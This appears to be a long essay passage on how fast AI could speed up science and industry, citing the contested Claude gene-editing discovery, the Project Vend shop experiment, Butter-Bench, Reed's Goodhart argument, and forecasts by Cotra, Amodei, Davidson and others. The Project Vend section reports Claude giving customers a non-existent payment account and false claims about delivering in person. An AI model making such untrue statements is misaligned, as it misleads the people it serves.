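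Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for four years. He told the New York Times, in a report that The Irish Times ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that more than a year earlier his team had made the discovery Anthropic credits to Claude. The team hadn't published it, but had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them.

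NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Outsiders can't settle the question yet, partly because Mestre's research is unpublished and Anthropic hasn't released the exact prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme itself, so its claim covers only the repeating pattern and the system the pattern suggests.

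If Claude found the pattern independently, it did in a day what few human specialists had done. Comparing its 21 hours with Mestre's four years would still be wrong, because his team spent those years studying the system as well as finding it. If Claude had learned of the team's work, the search would be poor evidence that AI can make discoveries. But Mestre's statement that his team found essentially the same thing is some reason to think the pattern is real.

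On either account, Claude did the fast part of the work, using existing data. When Anthropic announced the system, nobody at the company had worked out what it does, and human scientists were doing the laboratory experiments. The biochemist Aaron Engelhart told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that the results were interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing. Amodei called the system a possible new gene-editing mechanism, and testing that will take experiments limited by the speed of living cells.

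### A shop and a robot

Running a shop also tests how an AI deals with the world outside its computer, although most of the difficulty comes from people. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real jobs, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, called Project Vend, Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs moved the goods.

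Claude found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. It didn't accept an offer of $100 for a pack of drinks that cost about $15. At one point it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer.

Later that year, newer Claude models with better tools for tracking stock and customers did much better, and the shop rarely had a loss-making week. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures that made Claude check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. A second AI agent, which acted as the shop's chief executive, helped less and approved most of the generous deals it should have stopped. Claude also remained easy to fool. When Wall Street Journal journalists ran a version in their newsroom, they persuaded Claude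 to give away nearly everything, including a games console, and that shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

The shop improved within months, so the first version's failures are a poor guide to what AI will be able to do. But the improvement came partly from people who saw what went wrong and wrote new rules, so it doesn't show that Claude could have learned the same lessons alone.

Andon Labs also tested language models as the planners for a robot vacuum cleaner in Butter-Bench, a set of office errands such as finding the butter and bringing it to someone. In October 2025 the best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, while people operating the robot through the same controls completed 95%. The models often lost track of which way the robot was facing. Separate software handled the low-level movement and the robot needed only simple commands, which suggests that the models' understanding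 of space was the main problem. Both tests used models that companies have since replaced, so they are better evidence of which skills lag than of how large the gap is now.

### Reed's case for learning in the world

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that gaps like these will persist even after AI takes over AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. In his view, AI systems become good at what they get to practise, and AI companies lack the material to let them practise most jobs. An isolated data centre of brilliant AI researchers would therefore produce systems that scored ever better on tests but did badly in the outside world. To become superhuman at running companies or designing weapons, AI would have to learn from being used throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

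Reed thinks coding is an exception because the internet contains the work itself. For most other jobs, it contains mainly descriptions and advice. He compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary without any games. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. Even in coding, AI does better on tests than in real use. Reed reports that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test.

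The protein results count against the strongest version of this argument. Claude designed working binders for targets where human specialists had mostly failed, without years of practice in drug companies. Decades of published experiments gave it enough to work from, so "no examples" describes some fields much better than others. Anthropic's new laboratory partly supports Reed, however. The company put the people who train Claude in biology on the same team as the people who run the experiments, rather than waiting for a smarter model to work biology out alone. Reed allows that AI companies could recreate parts of the economy themselves, but expects this to take time and a lot of money.

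The obvious reply to Reed is that engineers often train robots in simulation and then transfer the result to a real machine. argmin's *Reticulating Splines*, a lecture from a graduate course on control, explains that nobody knows how accurate such a simulation has to be. A crude model can be enough, as in one study of self-driving cars where a simple, inaccurate model did as well as a detailed one. The usual explanation is that a machine can correct its errors as it goes if it can act quickly and forcefully enough, but nobody can say in advance how much speed and force it needs. The lecture concludes that "you have to try things out".

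A car can correct its steering many times a second, so its designers can tolerate a poor simulation. Someone who mixes proteins and waits to see whether they assemble can't correct them halfway, and so needs a much better prediction beforehand. Simulation therefore helps most in tasks where feedback is already fast.

Reed also raises an objection to simulation that he describes as more speculative. He argues that markets reveal what people want through what they buy, and that until people can buy something, this information doesn't exist anywhere, so even a perfect simulator couldn't include it. This is a good argument about products and elections, but it doesn't apply to chemistry. A reaction has a definite outcome whether or not anyone has tried it, and an AI could in principle calculate that outcome. The difficulty is that accurate calculations take a lot of computation, and methods that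 take less make errors. Reed's argument is therefore stronger against an AI trying to win over the public than against one trying to build a machine.

Running many copies of an AI at once would shorten the learning Reed has in mind. If 10,000 copies each work for a day and share what they learn, they gain about 27 years of experience. AI companies already have millions of customers, so their systems get a lot of practice at persuading and advising people. But if it takes six months to see whether a business strategy has worked, all 10,000 copies must still wait six months.

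The delay implied by Reed's argument also depends on how well skills transfer. He sees no good evidence that training on one set of tasks brings broad ability in others. The Ginkgo experiment offers a little evidence of transfer, because GPT-5, a general-purpose model, proposed workable mixtures before it had seen any results. Planning a series of experiments may be a fairly general skill, while knowing which results in a field are surprising probably takes experience in that field. Bodkin cites Reed to support his model's assumption of slow learning, which delays expert-level AI by 20 months in the model. If that estimate is roughly right, Reed's argument supports a longer takeoff, but not necessarily one that lasts decades.

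The most serious reply is that AI researchers might invent a system that learns as quickly as a talented person, or faster, so it wouldn't need to know how to run a company before it left the data centre. This is close to what Byrnes expects from brain-like AI. Reed answers that nobody could tell which learning method works best without trying them on a wide range of real problems. But researchers could test a method on hundreds of unfamiliar games, programming languages and withheld scientific datasets, and one that learned all of these quickly would probably learn many real jobs quickly too.

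Reed illustrates his view with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and the other players make it useless within minutes. A much faster learner might lose the first few rounds and still win.

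## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

Experiments with today's systems can't show how much faster technology would advance if AI did all the thinking, so estimates have to rely on judgement. In February 2026 Cotra proposed a question that makes these estimates easier to compare. Suppose that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. How many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years or so, would each calendar year then bring?

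### From no takeoff to centuries in a month

People who expect a fast takeoff would answer in the hundreds or more. As Cotra describes their view, AI will improve itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and will then need only months, weeks or even days to create things that would have taken people centuries. This assumes that the AI will need almost no long experiments or new factories. People who expect a slow takeoff also think AI will speed up its own development, but only gradually, because machines first have to take over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. In their view, physical changes would appear before AI could do all of a scientist's thinking, and the world would still become unrecognisable within years.

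Cotra suspects that most people who worry little about extinction expect no takeoff. They might think that AI will make research modestly faster, or that research will need AI's help just to keep up its old pace. Her impression isn't based on a survey.

The next table shows how much some possible answers would require. The second column assumes that thinking takes no time and that the number of projects running at once stays the same, so only experiments, construction and other waiting limit progress.

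| Years of progress per calendar year | Waiting that can remain, as a share of a project's original length | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 9 months |
| 10 | 10% | 5 years |
| 50 | 2% | 25 years |
| 400 | 0.25% | 200 years |

If progress speeds up 400-fold, a project that used to take ten years has to finish in nine days, unless the AI runs many more projects to make up for slower ones. The last column shows why Cotra thinks this question underlies so many other disagreements. A country with a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on its rivals if that lead gave it weapons 200 years ahead of theirs, but probably not if its weapons were only nine months ahead.

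### Amodei's tenfold estimate

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct laboratory robots or human staff.

Amodei lists five things that would limit even a very capable AI. Cells, animals and materials react at their own speed. Some questions lack data, as in particle physics, where cleverer physicists would still need a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Human laws and habits restrict which changes people will accept. The laws of physics can't be broken. He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

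He still guesses that AI could make biology at least ten times as fast, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He argues that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or measure cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

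The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because biologists in those years also had to find out what the repeating pattern did, which took newly sequenced virus genomes and experiments on bacteria. A cleverer scientist in 1990 would have lacked some of that evidence. Amodei's argument is stronger for discoveries that only required someone to connect existing results, but it is hard to say what share of discoveries are like that.

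Amodei, who heads a leading AI company and expects enormous changes from AI, is "very skeptical" that it could deliver a century of progress in one year, because that would require many things, including animal experiments and new equipment, to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which averages at least a century per year. The two views are compatible if AI runs many projects at once. Suppose every new treatment needs four successive year-long rounds of experiments. An AI that starts 1,000 treatments together would have none finished after three years but could have all 1,000 finished after four.

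He thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large, so a much better drug needs a much smaller trial. He estimates that a drug that works very well could get through the whole process in about a year.

Critics disagree with Amodei in both directions. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) argues that human failings, institutions and laws will hold progress back more than he thinks. A LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how he can be confident that a far more intelligent AI couldn't speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks he describes. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect faster progress than Amodei's central guess in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could drive a century of technological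 progress in a few years, which would be 25 years of progress per calendar year if it took four. None of these estimates is based on measuring how many experiments better thinking would save.

### How fast robots and factories could double

Developing new medicines mostly takes laboratories, but changing the whole economy takes many machines. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask how quickly machines could build more machines. They call their work a rough research note and have limited confidence in its methods.

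In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI directs human workers, perhaps through cameras and earphones. They guess that this could make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double as people who lose office jobs take up manual work. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to about 10. The first two numbers come from the gap between average and top workers or firms today. AI advice could probably close only part of the gap between firms, since some have better equipment or make easier products. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this by choosing a less extreme group of top firms.

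In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including building more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double with today's physical technology:

- American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
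- A robot that works day and night, and twice as productively as an average labourer on $40,000 a year, does about $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. New factories and rushed construction raise this to between one and two years, and cheaper planning by AI brings it back to about one.

Davidson and Hadshar trust the first method more, but it treats factories that make food or medicine as though they could make machine tools. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. These are a much better guide to what a growing economy would need. It also finds that physical output would double roughly every year. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates start from an economy in which skilled people run the machines, and assume that AI could replace them. Davidson and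 Hadshar's estimate is also not very precise, since an appendix to the same note ends by suggesting "a few years".

Growth would then speed up, because products usually get cheaper as firms make more of them. If robots become half as expensive to make, their number can double in half the time. Data from other industries suggest that the cost might halve after every one to five doublings. The table shows how long it would take for the doubling time to fall from one year to less than a week.

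| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Total doublings | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 18 | 5.9 years |
| 5 | 30 | 9.8 years |

Thirty doublings would multiply the number of robots by a billion. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that after about this much growth, humanoid robots would use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, so in the last row energy might run short just as growth became fastest. They point out that fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, so fast copying is physically possible for fairly complex things. But factories, mines and power stations might get cheaper more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

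Their headline figure of days or weeks therefore describes the end of a process that takes years and starts only when robots can do all physical work. Molecular machines come last in their account, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario starts with them. However, they say growth could be faster from the beginning if AI developed such machines early. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill argue that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that building a second identical factory can double output, while there is no gain from discovering the same idea twice.

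*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines an earlier stage, in which people still run the factories. Firms made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which couldn't do much useful work. Denain and Rivière assume that robots become good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money isn't a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere. The world's suppliers also make only enough precision gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

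Denain and Rivière conclude that firms could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. This is very fast growth, but the numbers are still small compared with the billions of people who do physical work. In one of their historical cases, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War, even with wartime urgency and huge government funding. AI managers and robot builders might do better, but Denain and Rivière deliberately leave both out.

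### Interviews with 25 researchers

Other researchers may see rapid AI progress differently from Amodei and Davidson, who have both spent years thinking about it. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from other firms or non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

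We can't infer from these proportions what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found 15 of the participants through relevant papers and workshops, and the other 10 through personal contacts and recommendations. People who take an intelligence explosion seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept, although Field and colleagues also looked for people who disagreed.

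The participants' reasons are more informative than their numbers. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Because the conversations were open-ended, someone who didn't mention computing power may still think it matters. Fifteen people distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, a weakness that Kirgis and colleagues later saw in their agents. One doctoral student expected slower progress in biology and drug discovery, where confirming a result can take months or years of laboratory work.

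Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often thought it would take new breakthroughs. One former company researcher said people inside the companies had seen earlier objections proved wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress may be more likely to join these companies, which have a financial reason to exaggerate it. Academics have the opposite incentive, since some said colleagues might treat them as cranks for discussing the subject. The interviews included too few people in each group to show which of these effects matters most.

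The participants also disagreed about whether companies would release models that can greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep these models for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep them internal, a slow takeoff could give outsiders less warning than its length suggests. METR's work at Anthropic has already shown that an acceleration can be visible in unreleased models before it is visible in public ones.

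### Probabilities that depend on the definition

The interviews contain people's reasons for expecting AI progress to accelerate or stall, but not probabilities for different takeoff speeds. Tom Davidson has given some. He measures takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. If AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 10% chance that this takes less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. He warned that these numbers were still changing, especially the 10% figure.

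Paul Christiano's probabilities are about world output. In his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised his chance of a fast takeoff to 40 or 50%, but lowered his chance of much more abrupt scenarios to below 10%. So the increase doesn't mean he had come to agree with Yudkowsky.

Christiano thinks the biggest question is how much money general AI earns before it transforms the economy. When he wrote the reply, he guessed that it earned billions of dollars a year and that this amount was growing two- to fourfold annually. If the amount starts at $5 billion and triples every year, it reaches $135 billion after three years and about $11 trillion after seven. If the transformation comes after seven years, AI will already have changed the economy a lot, and Christiano would very likely call the takeoff slow. If it comes after three, whether the takeoff counts as slow depends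 on how people value AI research that hasn't yet paid off. By this test, the sooner transformative AI comes, the more likely the takeoff is to count as fast.

A small change in timing can also change whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast. *The industrial explosion*, a forum version of the Forethought note, suggests that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output tenfold "within a few years". Suppose that total output rises equally fast and at a steady rate. If the tenfold rise takes five years, output grows by 58% a year and more than doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow. If it takes three years, output more than doubles in the first year, so the takeoff is fast. Two forecasters who agree about almost everything could therefore give opposite answers to a survey question.

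### How earlier forecasts have fared

Several forecasts have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In January 2023, Davidson guessed that investors would realise AI's importance and greatly increase their spending in about 2034. Astral Codex Ten soon called this "way too conservative". In 2025, one company researcher told Field and colleagues that the length of tasks AI could handle might need to double five more times to reach 40 hours, at about four months per doubling. That pointed to the spring of 2027, but Faisal reported in November 2026 that the newest models could already finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

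Forecasts of new physical technology have more often been too early than too late. Yudkowsky's guess of 2010 for molecular nanotechnology and the Nanofactory Collaboration's goals for 2023 were both far too optimistic.

We would expect this pattern if AI's abilities rise quickly while physical technology follows slowly. But it rests on only a few well-known forecasts, and predictions about AI haven't all erred in one direction. In 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its predicted date for automated coding by several years, but it has since come to expect faster progress again. The forecasts of physical technology also assumed that people would do the research.

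Nobody has yet automated all the intellectual work in any physical field, so no answer to Cotra's question can be checked yet. If a forecaster predicted the last two years of AI test scores well, that is some reason to trust their forecast of next year's scores. It is much weaker evidence that they can predict whether an AI could get a new machine working after three rounds of experiments when human engineers would need ten.
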